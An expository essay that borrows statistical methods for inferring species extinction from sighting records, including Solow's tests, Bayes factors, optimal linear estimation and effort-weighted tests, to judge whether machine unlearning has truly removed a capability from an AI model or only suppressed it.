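# How to declare a capability extinct from a record of rare elicitations

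## What would it mean for a model's capability to be extinct?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it loses a chosen capability. A capability is anything a model can do or state, such as answering questions on a topic, reciting a text or drawing a character. For image generators, the practice is usually called concept erasure. The evidence that the change worked is mostly a log of attempts to bring the capability out, nearly all of which failed. Ecologists have similar evidence when they judge whether a species is extinct from a few dated sightings and a patchy history of searches. Since the 1990s they have developed statistical methods for reasoning from such records. Whether those methods can help with a model depends on what "extinct" could mean for a capability, and that depends on how a model produces its answers.

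### How a language model samples its answers

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token, and the process repeats on the lengthened text. Under the basic rule a token v with logit y(v) has probability

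P(v) = exp(y(v)/T) / Σ exp(y(u)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and the temperature T sets how evenly the probability spreads. As T approaches zero the rule turns into greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token. Top-k sampling keeps the k highest-scoring tokens and sets the probability of all others to zero. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the text before it.

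One prompt can therefore yield many different answers, and a single try can mislead. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. They prompted Pythia 12B, an open language model, with the first half of a passage from its training data and checked whether it produced the second half, which was 50 tokens long. Greedy decoding went wrong at the thirty-seventh token, where the right token ranked second, and the output then diverged from the passage. Top-k sampling with k = 40 had a 16.2% chance of producing the entire second half in one try.

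An elicitation is an attempt to make a model show a capability, whether by prompting, repeated sampling or further training. The elicitation probability of a capability is the chance that one sampled answer to one fixed prompt shows it. This probability depends on what the tester accepts as success. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) reports a 14.3% probability that Llama 1 13B produces the exact continuation of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The probability rises to 35.8% if two slightly altered versions also count.

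### Unlearning, suppression and removal

Privacy was the early motive for unlearning. The European Union's data protection regulation, in force since 2018, lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Many researchers think this right extends to models trained on that data, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) says this is still debated. Copyright holders want models to stop reproducing their works, and developers who worry about misuse want models without hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry or hacking.

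Retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted material would keep that material from influencing the parameters, but this is often too expensive for the largest models. Developers also can't delete the material directly, because a model's parameters do not hold training examples as separate records. Most methods for generative models therefore adjust the finished model or the system around it. Bogen and colleagues point out that removing the influence of certain data from a model and keeping certain content out of its outputs are different aims that now share one name. By the same distinction, a capability is suppressed if it no longer appears in ordinary outputs but someone can still recover it from the model, and removed if it is no easier to obtain from the model than from one that never learned it.

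Much of what is called unlearning looks like suppression. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, sort the common methods by what they do: some lower the likelihood of particular answers, some scramble internal activity on the target topic, some overwrite one fact with another, some train the model to decline, and some only filter its output. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for something stricter. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a scale from behavioural suppression, through a weakening of the internal representation, to true forgetting. It places most gradient-based methods, which adjust the parameters by further training, at the lowest level, behavioural suppression.

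Image classifiers provide more direct evidence. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found that after unlearning, the classifiers' hidden features still separated the supposedly forgotten images well. Unlearning had changed the fit between those features and the final layer, which assigns the label. A linear probe, a simple new classifier applied directly to the hidden features, recovered close to the original accuracy. Image classifiers don't generate text, so we can't infer from this finding how common the problem is in language models. But the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion for language models, that stronger suppression need not mean better removal.

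### Why extinction has to be inferred

People very rarely see the last member of a species die, and nobody can yet tell from a language model's parameters that it lacks a capability. In both fields we have to infer extinction from searches. Even many failed searches can't prove extinction, which a single valid sighting would refute. Collectors took three specimens of the São Tomé grosbeak, a large forest canary, between 1888 and 1890. According to LibreTexts' *When is a Species Extinct?*, ornithologists had no later records and considered the bird extinct until its rediscovery in 1991.

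Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, use Bayes' theorem to put a number on absence. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the species is absent, and s the chance that the search would find it if it were present. If the search finds nothing, and false detections never happen, then

P(absent) = π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − s)).

If there is any real doubt at the start, the result reaches 1 only if s equals 1, and no field search is that good. After a poisoning campaign against yellow crazy ants in the town of Lismore, Australia, Henderson, Charlton and colleagues (2025), in *Eradication of Yellow Crazy Ants, Anoplolepis gracileps Smith, from Lismore*, set π at 0.5 and estimated s at 57% for a single surviving nest, which gives a 70% probability of absence. For five nests, the probability was 98%. The authorities provisionally accepted in December 2019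 that the ants were gone. In February 2021 a member of the public reported one, and inspectors then found 13 infested premises within 300 metres. Henderson and colleagues think a few ants survived the treatment. The calculation had left about a 30% chance that a single nest remained, so the ants' return hardly discredits it.

A sighting refutes extinction only if it is valid, and an apparent sighting of a model's capability may not be. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests give a model so much new information that they may re-teach it the material it was supposed to have unlearned.

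### Why zero is the wrong target

An elicitation probability of exactly zero is a bad definition of extinction, though it seems the natural one. The exponential function never reaches zero, so under ordinary sampling almost every string keeps some positive probability. Even picking tokens blindly from Llama 1's vocabulary of 32,000 would reproduce a given 50-token passage with a probability of about 10⁻²²⁵, which is positive but negligible. Some decoding rules do produce exact zeros, but a zero can result from the rule rather than the model's parameters. With the same prompt and parameters, the Pythia passage had probability zero under greedy decoding and 16.2% under top-k sampling.

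A model that never learned a fact can still produce it. On a question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model retrained without a certain phone number may still generate it, because of what the training data taught it about phone numbers in general. They also cite CommonCanvas, an image generator that can draw Mickey Mouse on request even though its only training pictures of the character came from personal photographs. Yoon and colleagues note that a model retrained without some text may still give partly correct answers about it, whereas a model that refuses every question scores near zero. A score well below that of a model never trained on the subject therefore more likely indicates suppression than especially thorough removal.

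### A working definition

The standard therefore has to be relative. A workable definition is that a capability is extinct when, at a stated level of access and effort, it is no easier to obtain from the model than from one that never learned it. Neither field has adopted the definition in this form. Let U(n) be the probability that n tries elicit the capability at least once from the model after unlearning, and R(n) the same probability for a model that never learned it. The capability is extinct up to effort N if U(n) ≤ R(n) for every n from 1 to N.

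Suppose the elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 for the unlearned model and 1 in 10 million for the comparison model. A tester who draws 100 samples from each will most likely see no successes, since the chance of any is only about 1% even for the unlearned model. With 50,000 samples from each, the chances of at least one success are about 99% and 0.5%. The capability was never extinct up to 50,000 tries, but the smaller test was very unlikely to show this. The definition needs a ceiling N on the number of tries because, with unlimited tries, any model with a positive elicitation probability is nearly certain to succeed eventually, including the comparison model. Hayes and colleagues suggest setting the tolerance for extraction by the number of queries an adversary could make, and the same reasoning could be used to choose N.

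Access matters as much as the number of tries. A tester may be able only to send prompts, or may be able to control the sampling, read the hidden features or train the parameters further. In the image classifiers that Gao and colleagues examined, the capability looks extinct to a tester who sees only labels. Whether a probe of the hidden features shows that it survives depends on how well the same probe works on a classifier that never saw the class, since general visual features might separate that class too.

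The comparison with a model that never learned comes from unlearning research. In the strict sense that Yoon and colleagues defend, unlearning is exact when it yields the same distribution of models as retraining on all the data except a precisely specified "forget set". Approximate versions let the two distributions differ up to some tolerance. Because this standard applies to documents rather than capabilities, unlearning can meet it without making a capability extinct. If the same fact also appears in documents outside the forget set, the retrained model still learns it, and the capability remains after unlearning.

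A claim of extinction requires a comparison model that lacks the capability, whatever documents must be left out of its training data to achieve that. The weak point of this definition is that someone has to decide what to leave out. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a model without Spiderman should lack only the copyrighted images or also photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, and they regard such choices as difficult, if not arbitrary. Two testers could choose differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same model, so a claim of extinction has to state what was left out of the comparison model's training data.

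### Functional extinction

Ecologists have a weaker notion, "functional extinction", that fits suppression rather well. McCrea, Cheale and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring species extinction from sighting data*, list three senses of the term, following the ecologist Ivan Jarić. A species may have declined so far that it contributes almost nothing to its ecosystem, it may be at very low abundance, or it may persist for now but fail to reproduce, so that it is bound to die out.

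By analogy, a capability that ordinary users never encounter is functionally extinct in the first sense, even if it remains intact in the parameters. A capability with a very low elicitation probability resembles the second. The third has no counterpart, since a stored capability does not age. Erased concepts can even return, as Gao and colleagues note, when simple fine-tuning, the routine further training of a finished model, accidentally restores them.

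None of these senses involves comparing the site with a place where the species never lived, and researchers often settle for a threshold. *Habitat degradation and indiscriminate hunting differentially impact faunal communities*, a study of Southeast Asian forests, counts a species as functionally extinct at a site if fewer than 2.5% of camera-trap locations recorded it. That threshold would be far too lenient for hazardous knowledge, because if each attempt has a 2.5% chance of eliciting the knowledge, a hundred attempts have a 92% chance of eliciting it at least once.

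Ecologists disagree about how much "extinct" should cover. Reed (2026), in *Extaille*, accepts "functionally extinct" if the writer names the function lost. Tremblay (2026), in *Stochastic extinction*, would treat a lineage as effectively lost once a self-replacing population has little chance of remaining attainable over a stated period, but grants that reserving "extinct" for the death of the last individual is more conservative and easier to audit. The working definition for capabilities leans toward the conservative use, but it keeps Tremblay's requirement to state terms, replacing the time horizon with access and effort.

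### Where the two fields match

The table below matches terms from the two fields. No source in either field proposes this analogy, and it fails in some respect in every row.

| In ecology | For a model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Capability | Testers choose where a capability begins and ends |
| Abundance | Elicitation probability | A capability has no members to count |
| Sighting | An elicitation judged successful | A lucky guess can look the same |
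| Survey | A batch of prompts, samples or training steps | Testers can repeat it on an identical copy |
| Habitat | The prompts, languages and settings where the capability might appear | Nobody has a map of it |
| Observer | The tester, or the program that grades answers | Some tests teach the model what they test for |
| Extinction date | Date of the unlearning, if it worked | Developers already know it |

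The first row causes the most trouble in practice. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that is meant to forget that Paris is the capital of France must also stop stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France, a question that has no equivalent for species.

### Eradication as the closer parallel

Some of the mismatches shrink if we compare unlearning with the eradication of an invasive species instead of a natural extinction. In a natural extinction, the population dwindles over years, often for obscure reasons, and the analyst must infer from gaps in the record whether and when it vanished. An eradication starts with a campaign on known dates, after which the record is almost all zeros. Sakamoto, Kumagai and Goka (2017), in *Declaration of local chemical eradication of the Argentine ant*, followed two sites in Tokyo where poisoning began in April 2011. The last ants turned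 up in months 21 and 26 of the programme, respectively. From the trapping and pesticide records, they estimated that the chance of survivors had fallen to 1% by months 38 and 42, and they declared eradication in retrospect. Unlearning likewise involves a dated intervention followed by a run of tests that find little.

The campaign itself is also evidence. Ramsey and colleagues imagine two islands where managers poison rats, one with complete bait coverage and one with large gaps. The managers then survey both islands equally and find no rats. Confidence that the rats are gone should be higher for the first island, because π was higher before the survey began. Similarly, π should start much lower for a model that was only trained to refuse than for one retrained without the material, even if both then pass the same test.

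Eradication work can also make survivors harder to find. Vattiato, Garvey and colleagues (2024), in *Optimising Control Device Luring Strategies for Invasive Predator Control*, modelled the trapping of brushtail possums in a New Zealand forest. They inferred a small, easily trapped group and a larger trap-shy one, with a mean chance of 0.28 per night that a possum meeting a trap would interact with it. Kill-traps take the bold animals first, so the share of trap-shy survivors rises and the catch falls faster than the population does. For that reason the field team also used cameras and chew-cards, which record the tooth marks of passing animals. Tests of unlearning can similarly overestimate how much has been removed. Yoon and colleagues observe that methods built to block certain responses optimise what the usual benchmarks count. Relying on such a benchmark is like surveying the remaining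 possums with only the traps used to kill the others.

The parallel fails because a frozen model, one whose parameters nobody is changing, stays the same over time. Surviving ants or rats breed, so a population that escaped the first search becomes easier to find later. Ramsey and colleagues build this growth into their estimates of s, and it partly justifies the rule of thumb that two years without a detection means success. In a frozen model, a capability with an elicitation probability of one in a million will have the same probability next year, so two years without a detection add no evidence if nobody ran a test. Only more testing or a different kind of search can change the verdict.

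Another search in December 2026 also found no published work that applies the statistics of extinction or eradication to unlearned capabilities, but the search was short, so finding nothing is weak evidence here too. The closest work it found was Marcel Böhme's 2018 article on software testing as species discovery, which *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) cites.

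## What can a long gap since the last sighting tell us?

Conservation bodies once treated a species as extinct after a fixed period without a sighting. According to Jarić and Ebenhard (2010), in *A method for inferring extinction based on sighting records*, the period was 50 years for both the IUCN, which keeps the Red List of threatened species, and CITES, the convention on the wildlife trade. The number was arbitrary and didn't account for how often people used to see the species. A 50-year gap is strong evidence of extinction for a bird that used to appear every spring, but weak evidence for a fish like the coelacanth, which went unrecorded for all of human history until someone found a live one in 1938 (Smith and Solow, *Missing and presumed lost*).

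To judge whether a capability has disappeared, the statistical methods compare the length of the gap since the last sighting with the earlier rate of sightings. To illustrate them all, suppose testers run 1,000 equal batches of tests over successive versions of a model, each trained further from the one before. They elicit the capability five times, in batches 80, 190, 310, 450 and 600, and never in the last 400.

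### Sightings at a constant rate

Andrew Solow published the simplest test for extinction in 1993. Observation runs from time 0 to time T, and the last of n sightings falls at t_n. The null hypothesis is that the species is still alive at T. Solow assumed that while the species is alive, sightings follow a stationary Poisson process, meaning they occur independently at a constant average rate.

In such a process, once we know the number of sightings, their times are scattered like n points dropped at random on the interval from 0 to T. Each point has a chance t_n/T of landing at or before t_n. The chance that all n of them do, and so leave a final gap at least as long as the one observed, is

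p = (t_n/T)^n.

For the invented record this is (600/1000)⁵, or 0.078. If the capability had survived and successes had kept occurring at a constant rate, about 8% of records with five successes would end in a gap this long or longer. That is above the conventional 5% threshold, but about 90 more failed batches would lower it to the threshold. The same model gives t_n(n + 1)/n as a best estimate of the extinction time, which here is batch 720, one average gap after the last success.

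McInerny, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *Significance of sighting rate in inferring extinction and threat*, took a more direct route. They wanted to compare species that people see at very different rates, and they tried their method on the slipper orchids of Vietnam. The invented record has five successes in the first 600 batches, a rate of n/t_n, or 1 in 120. If that rate had continued, the chance of a silence as long as the observed one would be

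p = (1 − n/t_n)^(T − t_n),

which comes to 0.035. A tester with a 5% threshold would now declare the capability extinct, from the same five successes and with the same assumption of a constant rate that gave 0.078 before. The sighting-rate formula always produces the lower figure of the two, because it treats an estimated rate as the true one. Five events pin down a rate poorly. The true rate could easily be 1 in 200, and then 400 empty batches would have a 13% chance. Solow's formula avoids the problem because it never needs an estimate of the rate.

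### From a p-value to the odds of survival

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this long if the species survives. Neither figure is the probability that the capability survives, though people often read them that way, and Jarić and Ebenhard themselves describe such values as the probability that a species is still present. Calculating the probability of survival from the record requires Bayes' theorem. For that, Solow derived a Bayes factor, the probability of the record if the species survived divided by its probability if the species died out.

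The derivation is short. Suppose the species was alive for a stretch of length τ. If we average over the unknown sighting rate with a prior that favours no order of magnitude, the probability of n sightings at the given times is proportional to 1/τⁿ. For a surviving species τ equals T, which gives 1/Tⁿ. For an extinct one the date is unknown, and Solow took every date between 0 and T as equally likely. So we average 1/τⁿ over those dates, counting zero for all dates before t_n, when someone saw the species later. Dividing one result by the other gives

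B = (n − 1) / ((T/t_n)^(n−1) − 1),

the form that McCrea and colleagues print in their review, *Inferring species extinction from sighting data*. The invented record has B = 4/((1000/600)⁴ − 1), or 0.60. If we began with even odds, the probability of survival is now 37%, a long way from the 8% that a careless reading of the p-value would suggest.

B is so close to 1 partly because the extinction hypothesis doesn't specify when extinction happened. It spreads the probability over all 1,000 batches, and the success at batch 600 rules out the first 600. The number of sightings also matters. With the last sighting still at batch 600, two sightings give B = 1.5 and ten give 0.09, because a long gap is stronger evidence of extinction when sightings used to be frequent. IMERSS's *Solow calculation (Prior I)*, an online guide to the formula, says the opposite, that fewer sightings lower the odds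 that a species persists.

### Sightings that were already thinning out

Most species decline before they go extinct. Sightings become rarer as numbers fall, so a long gap since the last sighting may reflect continued decline rather than extinction. Solow (1993), in *Inferring extinction in a declining population*, replaced the constant sighting rate with exp(a₀ + a₁t), where a₁ is negative. This rate shrinks exponentially until extinction and is zero afterwards.

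The speed of the decline, a₁, is unknown, and Solow found a way to do without it. The probability of a set of sighting times depends on a₁ only through their sum, s. Among records with the same n and the same s, every arrangement is therefore equally likely, however fast the decline. We can produce such an arrangement by dropping n − 1 points at random on a line of length s, which cuts it into n pieces whose lengths add up to s. The latest sighting time corresponds to the longest piece, and the statistician R. A. Fisher had worked out in 1929 how long the longest piece tends to be. The probability that it is no longer than x is

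F(x) = 1 − Σ (−1)^(i−1) C(n, i) (1 − ix/s)^(n−1),

where i runs from 1 to the whole part of s/x and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. Since no sighting can fall after T, the test is

p = F(t_n)/F(T).

In the invented record, s is 1,630, F(600) is 0.251 and F(1000) is 0.888, so p is 0.28. The gap that looked borderline under a constant rate is no longer unusual.

More failures would hardly change this. Once T exceeds s, F(T) equals 1 and p stays at F(t_n), however many more batches fail. For the invented record, p would reach this floor of 0.25 at batch 1,630. The floor exists because an exponentially declining rate gives a finite expected number of future sightings, even over unlimited time, so a living population can easily go unseen forever.

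Smith and Solow describe a real case in which the declining-rate test had already reached its floor, though they do not point this out. The modern record of the Caribbean monk seal consists of five sightings, in 1915, 1922, 1932, 1948 and 1952. They used the 1915 sighting to mark the start of the record and left it out of the count. By 2011 the constant-rate test gave 0.022, and on that basis they thought it safe to call the seal extinct. The declining-rate test gave 0.17, and its formula would still give 0.17 after another century without a sighting. They add that nothing in the record points to a decline before 1952, which makes the assumption of a declining rate also questionable.

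Solow's example was the black-footed ferret in Wyoming, with 28 monthly sightings between 1972 and 1984 and none from then until the end of 1990. Sightings had become less frequent from the start, so he used the declining-rate test, which gave a p-value of 0.050. The constant-rate formula gives about 1 in 80,000 for the same data. Solow also simulated how often his test detects a real extinction when observation lasts twice as long as the species did. With 20 sightings, the test detected the extinction in 85% of runs if the sighting rate had fallen to about 61% of its starting level by the time of extinction. If the rate had fallen to about 14%, the test detected it in 32% of runs with 20 sightings and 14% with ten. He called it a paradox that extinction is easier to detect in a common species than in a rare one.

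The Bayes factor also has a version for declining sighting rates, which Rout and colleagues built in 2009 for eradications of invasive species. The rate falls as t^(−a), with a between 0 and 1, and n(1 − a) replaces n in Solow's formula. If a is 0.5, the invented record gives B = 1.30, so the same 400 empty batches are now slight evidence for survival.

### Reading only the latest sightings

If the conclusion depends so heavily on the shape of the decline, we might prefer a method that does not require us to specify it. Solow and Roberts proposed one in 2003 and illustrated it with collection records of nine orchid species from Mauritius. It uses only the last two sightings. Given that the second-to-last fell at t_(n−1), the last one could have fallen anywhere between there and T. If the rate is roughly even over that stretch, the chance that it fell as early as it did is

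p = (t_n − t_(n−1))/(T − t_(n−1)).

For the invented record this is 150/550, or 0.27. The testers don't need to know when observation began or how many successes came earlier, but the test has less power because it uses only the last two of the five successes. To reach 5%, the run of failures since the last success must be 19 times as long as the gap between the last two successes, which here means 2,850 failed batches.

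A single gap is weak evidence, so Jarić and Ebenhard instead used the average gap between sightings plus the average change from one gap to the next. The gaps in the invented record are 110, 120, 140 and 150 batches. They average 130 and lengthen by about 13 each time, so the index is (130 + 13)/(130 + 13 + 400), or 0.26. For the ferret, the index was 0.068, slightly more cautious than Solow's 0.050.

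Optimal linear estimation, the best-known method of this kind, uses the k most recent sightings. It rests on a theorem about extremes. Whatever the distribution of a long record, provided it has an end point, its latest few values follow approximately one family of distributions, the Weibull form. *When Did Carcharocles megalodon Become Extinct?*, which applies the method to fossils of a giant shark, explains it as using the spacing of recent records to infer when no more will come. The spacing sets a shape parameter,

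ν = (1/(k − 1)) Σ ln[(t_n − t_(n−k+1))/(t_n − t_(n−i))],

with i running from 1 to k − 2, and the significance level is

p = exp(−k[(T − t_n)/(T − t_(n−k+1))]^(1/ν)).

Two published versions of the formula for ν contain errors, so readers should check the copy they use. The table in McCrea and colleagues omits the logarithm, and an index in Smith and Solow's version would make the first term divide by zero. The form given here reproduces Smith and Solow's ν of 0.76 for the monk seal, for which p is 0.072. For the invented record, with k = 5, ν is 0.52 and p is 0.37.

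The method can also estimate the date of extinction as a weighted sum of the k sighting times. The weights add up to 1, and some must be negative because the estimate has to fall later than every sighting. The best-known application is to the dodo, whose ten latest confirmed sightings ran from 1598 to 1662, with a gap of 24 years before the last. The estimated extinction date was about 1690, with a 95% interval from 1669 to 1797.

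Records found later in the archives provide a check on this estimate. National Geographic's *The dodo is dead, long live the dodo* reports that Isaac Joan Lamotius, governor of Mauritius, mentioned living dodos in his notes at least twelve times between 1685 and 1688. If he was right, dodos survived for decades after the last confirmed sighting in 1662, as the method had estimated. The ornithologist Anthony Cheke doubts it. He told Live Science's *Dodo Tales* that by the 1660s people on the main island used the name "dodo" for a different flightless bird, the red rail. In any case, the dodo calculation dates an extinction that nobody disputes. Determining whether a species is extinct at all is harder, and with only ten sightings, even the estimated date of the dodo's extinction has an interval 128 years wide.

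### Why one record gives so many answers

The last column of the table shows how many failed batches after the last success each method needs to reach 5%. For the Bayes factor, 5% is the probability of survival, starting from even odds. For the other methods, it is the p-value.

| Method | Result after 400 failed batches | Failed batches needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Sighting rate (McInerny and colleagues) | p = 0.035 | about 360 |
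| Constant rate (Solow) | p = 0.078 | about 490 |
| Bayes factor, constant rate (Solow) | B = 0.60, or 37% survival | about 1,180 |
| Last two sightings (Solow and Roberts) | p = 0.27 | 2,850 |
| Declining rate (Solow) | p = 0.28 | never |
| Optimal linear estimation | p = 0.37 | about 1,720 |

All six calculations are correct, but they make different assumptions about the sighting rate after batch 600, when there were no sightings from which to estimate it. The methods at the top assume that the old rate continued, which would have produced about three successes in the 400 attempts that failed. The declining-rate test allows the rate to fall, in which case very few successes are missing. The last-two test and optimal linear estimation assume less and therefore have less power. Optimal linear estimation is also poorly suited to this record, because its theorem concerns the latest few of many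 sightings and there are only five in total. Smith and Solow raise the same objection to their own use of it on the monk seal.

How often sightings occurred just before the gap can matter more than how long the gap has lasted. *Inferring Extinction Year using a Bayesian Approach* (Kodikara, Demirhan and colleagues, 2020) analyses physical evidence of the ivory-billed woodpecker, a large bird of the southern United States whose last certain record dates from 1939. Its model assumes a constant yearly chance of a certain sighting, estimated at about one half, and gives a median extinction year of 1940 with an upper bound of 1944. The bound is only five years after the last record because, at that rate, a surviving species would go unrecorded for five years only about 3% of the time. If the few remaining woodpeckers had become much harder to find, the bound would be far too early.

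We usually can't determine from the sightings which assumption is right, and McCrea and colleagues regard it as impossible to test the assumptions from sighting data alone. The gaps in the invented record lengthen slightly, as they would in a slow decline, but five random points with no decline will often look the same.

Comparisons across many species have not settled which method is best either. *Effects of recent environmental change on accuracy of inferences of extinction status* tested the methods on small experimental communities and on recorded losses of wild populations. Optimal linear estimation was the most reliable overall, though no method was best in every situation. *Examining the Extinction of the Barbary Lion*, however, cites a study of North American birds presumed extinct, in which the constant-rate model fitted the records at least as well as more complicated ones. Jarić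 and Ebenhard simulated their index in 36 scenarios and compared it with published results for the older methods. The constant-rate and sighting-rate methods were more prone to declare extinction falsely. The last-two test, optimal linear estimation and their own index were more cautious and more often missed real extinctions. Jarić and Ebenhard note that caution is better when a false declaration does more harm than a missed extinction, which is surely the case for hazardous knowledge in a model.

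### What the record has to be like

All of these methods need independent sightings. McCrea and colleagues suggest counting several sightings on one date at one place as a single sighting. For a model, the equivalent would be successes that reuse a prompt already known to work. If the five successes in the invented record came from only three independent discoveries, the constant-rate value would rise from 0.078 to 0.22. Eradication campaigns also break independence, because a sighting is often a kill and so contributes to the decline. Something similar happens when developers train the model against each successful elicitation.

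The constant-rate and declining-rate tests also need a start date. A long-term survey has an obvious one, but the analyst often has to use the first sighting, which then no longer counts towards n. Starting the invented record at batch 80 leaves four successes in 920 batches, and the constant-rate value becomes (520/920)⁴, or 0.10. The last-two test and optimal linear estimation don't need one.

The methods also need different numbers of sightings. Solow's constant-rate formula works with a single sighting, though with little power. For optimal linear estimation, most analysts follow Solow's advice to use between five and ten, because the test is weak with fewer and additional sightings reach too far back for the theorem to hold. An experiment with microscopic communities found that accuracy kept improving as more sightings were used, but McCrea and colleagues point out that nobody has checked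 whether the Weibull form still held in those cases. Assuming a steady sighting rate also means assuming steady searching, though some later models let the search effort vary.

McCrea and colleagues advise choosing one method beforehand, based on an understanding of how the sightings came about, and would not normally endorse running every method to see whether they agree. Some ecologists have recommended running them all because different methods respond to different features of a record, but Jarić and Ebenhard disagree because the results may only confuse matters. Choosing one method beforehand seems right, because the six results above rest on incompatible assumptions. Averaging them or counting how many agree has no clear meaning, and a tester free to choose afterwards could report 0.035 or 0.37. It is still reasonable to vary an assumption within the chosen method, such as the prior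 in a Bayesian calculation, as McCrea and colleagues recommend.

### A series of versions

The rest of this argument extrapolates from ecology to AI models. The tests make sense only if the capability could have disappeared during the period the record covers. A capability can disappear across checkpoints (the copies of a model that developers save during training) or across public releases. If later training gradually weakens an old skill, and testers run the same battery on every version, the successes form a record much like a sighting record.

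Suppose the 1,000 batches are 100 for each of ten versions. A version doesn't change while the testers work on it, so only the number of successes per version can show whether the success rate changed. Versions 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 had one success each, and the others had none. The constant-rate test gives the same result when the batches are grouped this way, because the chance that all five successes fall in the first six of ten versions is still 0.6⁵, or 0.078.

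The last-two test is unreliable here. Its p-value of 0.27 came from the 150 batches between the last two successes, but where those successes fell within versions 5 and 6 was due to chance. With the same counts per version, the gap could have been anywhere from 1 to 199 batches, and p anywhere from 0.002 to 0.33. For data like these, a model that counts successes per version is safer.

Unlike an extinct species, a capability that disappears from one version of a model can return in a later one. Fine-tuning can restore a suppressed capability, and a later release may relearn lost material from new documents. A long gap therefore supports, at most, a conclusion about the versions that the testers examined.

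Deliberate unlearning has a known date. If the developers applied it between versions 6 and 7, we no longer have to spread the probability of the extinction date over 1,000 batches, and the Bayes factor for survival at the old rate drops from 0.60 to (600/1000)⁵, or 0.078. Starting from even odds, the chance that the capability survives unchanged is then 7%.

Usually, however, the main worry is that the capability survived in a suppressed form. Suppose the unlearning cut its success rate to a tenth of what it was. The 400 later batches then count for as much as 40 earlier ones, and the Bayes factor for suppression against complete disappearance is (600/640)⁵, or 0.72. The 400 failures are therefore only weak evidence against suppression, even though they seem to be strong evidence against the capability having survived unchanged. The declining-rate test showed a similar problem, but a sudden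 drop is worse than a gradual one because the successes before the unlearning contain no hint of it.

### A frozen model

For a single frozen model, the gap has no meaning at all. Kodikara and colleagues' equations make it easy to see why. If a species survives to the end of the record and has a chance p of a certain sighting in each year, the probability of the particular record is

pⁿ(1 − p)^(T − n).

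For a frozen model, what we can infer from the record depends on how many sightings there were, not when they came. Timing matters only for a species that may have died out partway through the record. A frozen model can't lose a capability between batch 600 and batch 1,000, so if any of the five successes is valid, the capability is still present at batch 1,000.

If all five successes came in the first five batches and 995 failures followed, the constant-rate test would put the chance of this at about 3 in a trillion and reject the hypothesis that the capability survives. But if the model is frozen, the right conclusion is that something about the testing changed. Perhaps the testers used their best prompts first, or a company that hosts the model added a filter in front of it.

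Even without such complications, a tester who applies the gap test to frozen models at the 5% level will wrongly declare about one in twenty surviving capabilities extinct, despite having recorded successes from the same model.

For a frozen model, one valid sighting also refutes extinction at any earlier date. A valid success next year would prove that the model had the capability during every test that failed to elicit it this year.

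Many claims of unlearning rest on tests of one frozen model in which every attempt to elicit the capability failed. Such a record has no last sighting, so none of the formulas in the table apply to it. The evidence has to come from the number of failures and how likely each attempt was to succeed if the model had the capability.

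## How does search effort change the meaning of a failure to find?

A run of 400 failed batches is strong evidence against a capability if each batch was likely to elicit it, but almost no evidence if each batch had very little chance of doing so. The gap tests ignore this by treating all stretches of time as equal, although search effort varies in practice. Botanists lose access to a region during a war, and testers may run thousands of prompts on one version of a model and a few dozen on the next. *Experimentally testing the accuracy of an extinction estimator* found that changes in search effort affected the accuracy of optimal linear estimation in laboratory populations with known extinction dates.

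### Counting effort instead of years

The simplest repair is to measure the gap in effort. McCarthy (1998), in *Identifying declining and threatened species with museum data*, modified Solow's constant-rate test in this way for museum records of Australian marsupials and monotremes. If eᵢ is the effort in year i, the test becomes

p = (Σ eᵢ up to t_n / Σ eᵢ up to T)ⁿ,

which is the share of all effort that came before the last sighting, raised to the number of sightings.

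The invented record of five successes in 1,000 equal batches gave p = 0.078. Suppose the testers had used a quarter as many prompts in each of the last 400 batches. Those 400 batches would then represent as much effort as 100 of the earlier ones, and p would rise to (600/700)⁵, or 0.46. With four times as many prompts in each, p would fall to 0.0015.

Roberts and Jarić, in *Inferring the extinction of species known only from a single specimen*, applied the method to orchids from Madagascar. They measured effort by the number of orchid specimens of all species collected each year. With a single sighting, p is the share of effort that came before it, so reaching 5% takes 19 times as much effort afterwards as before. Species whose only specimen dates from 1880 reached that threshold in 1958, while those from 1883 were estimated to reach it between 2011 and 2033. A three-year difference in collection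 date delayed the date of reaching the threshold by more than half a century because collectors were unusually busy in those three years.

This measure treats every specimen as an equal chance of finding the missing orchid, wherever the collector went. Roberts and Jarić note that the method assumes even collecting across the island, and they did not analyse where the collecting took place. A thousand specimens from accessible lowlands would give little evidence of whether an orchid that grows on one remote ridge still survives.

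### Separating survival from detection

Caley and Barry (2014), in *Quantifying Extinction Probabilities from Sighting Records*, used separate probabilities for the two explanations of a period without sightings. In their model, a population has some chance of dying out each year and, while it survives, some chance of being detected. They estimated both from the sightings alone, without data on search effort. They applied the model to the red fox in Tasmania, where signs of an introduction had led to an eradication programme. People found fox carcasses in 2001, 2003, 2005 and 2006, and none from 2007 to 2012.

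With both probabilities held constant over time, the median estimates were 51% for yearly detection and 19% for yearly extinction. (The paper's text calls the 19% a survival probability, but a population with a 19% chance of surviving each year would be very unlikely to have left carcasses over six years.) The probability that foxes were still present in 2013 was 6.2%.

Four carcasses give only a rough estimate of the yearly detection probability, with a 95% interval from 20% to 82%. If foxes were alive and the yearly probability was 51%, the chance of six years in a row without a detection was about 1%. If the yearly probability was 20%, that chance was about 26%.

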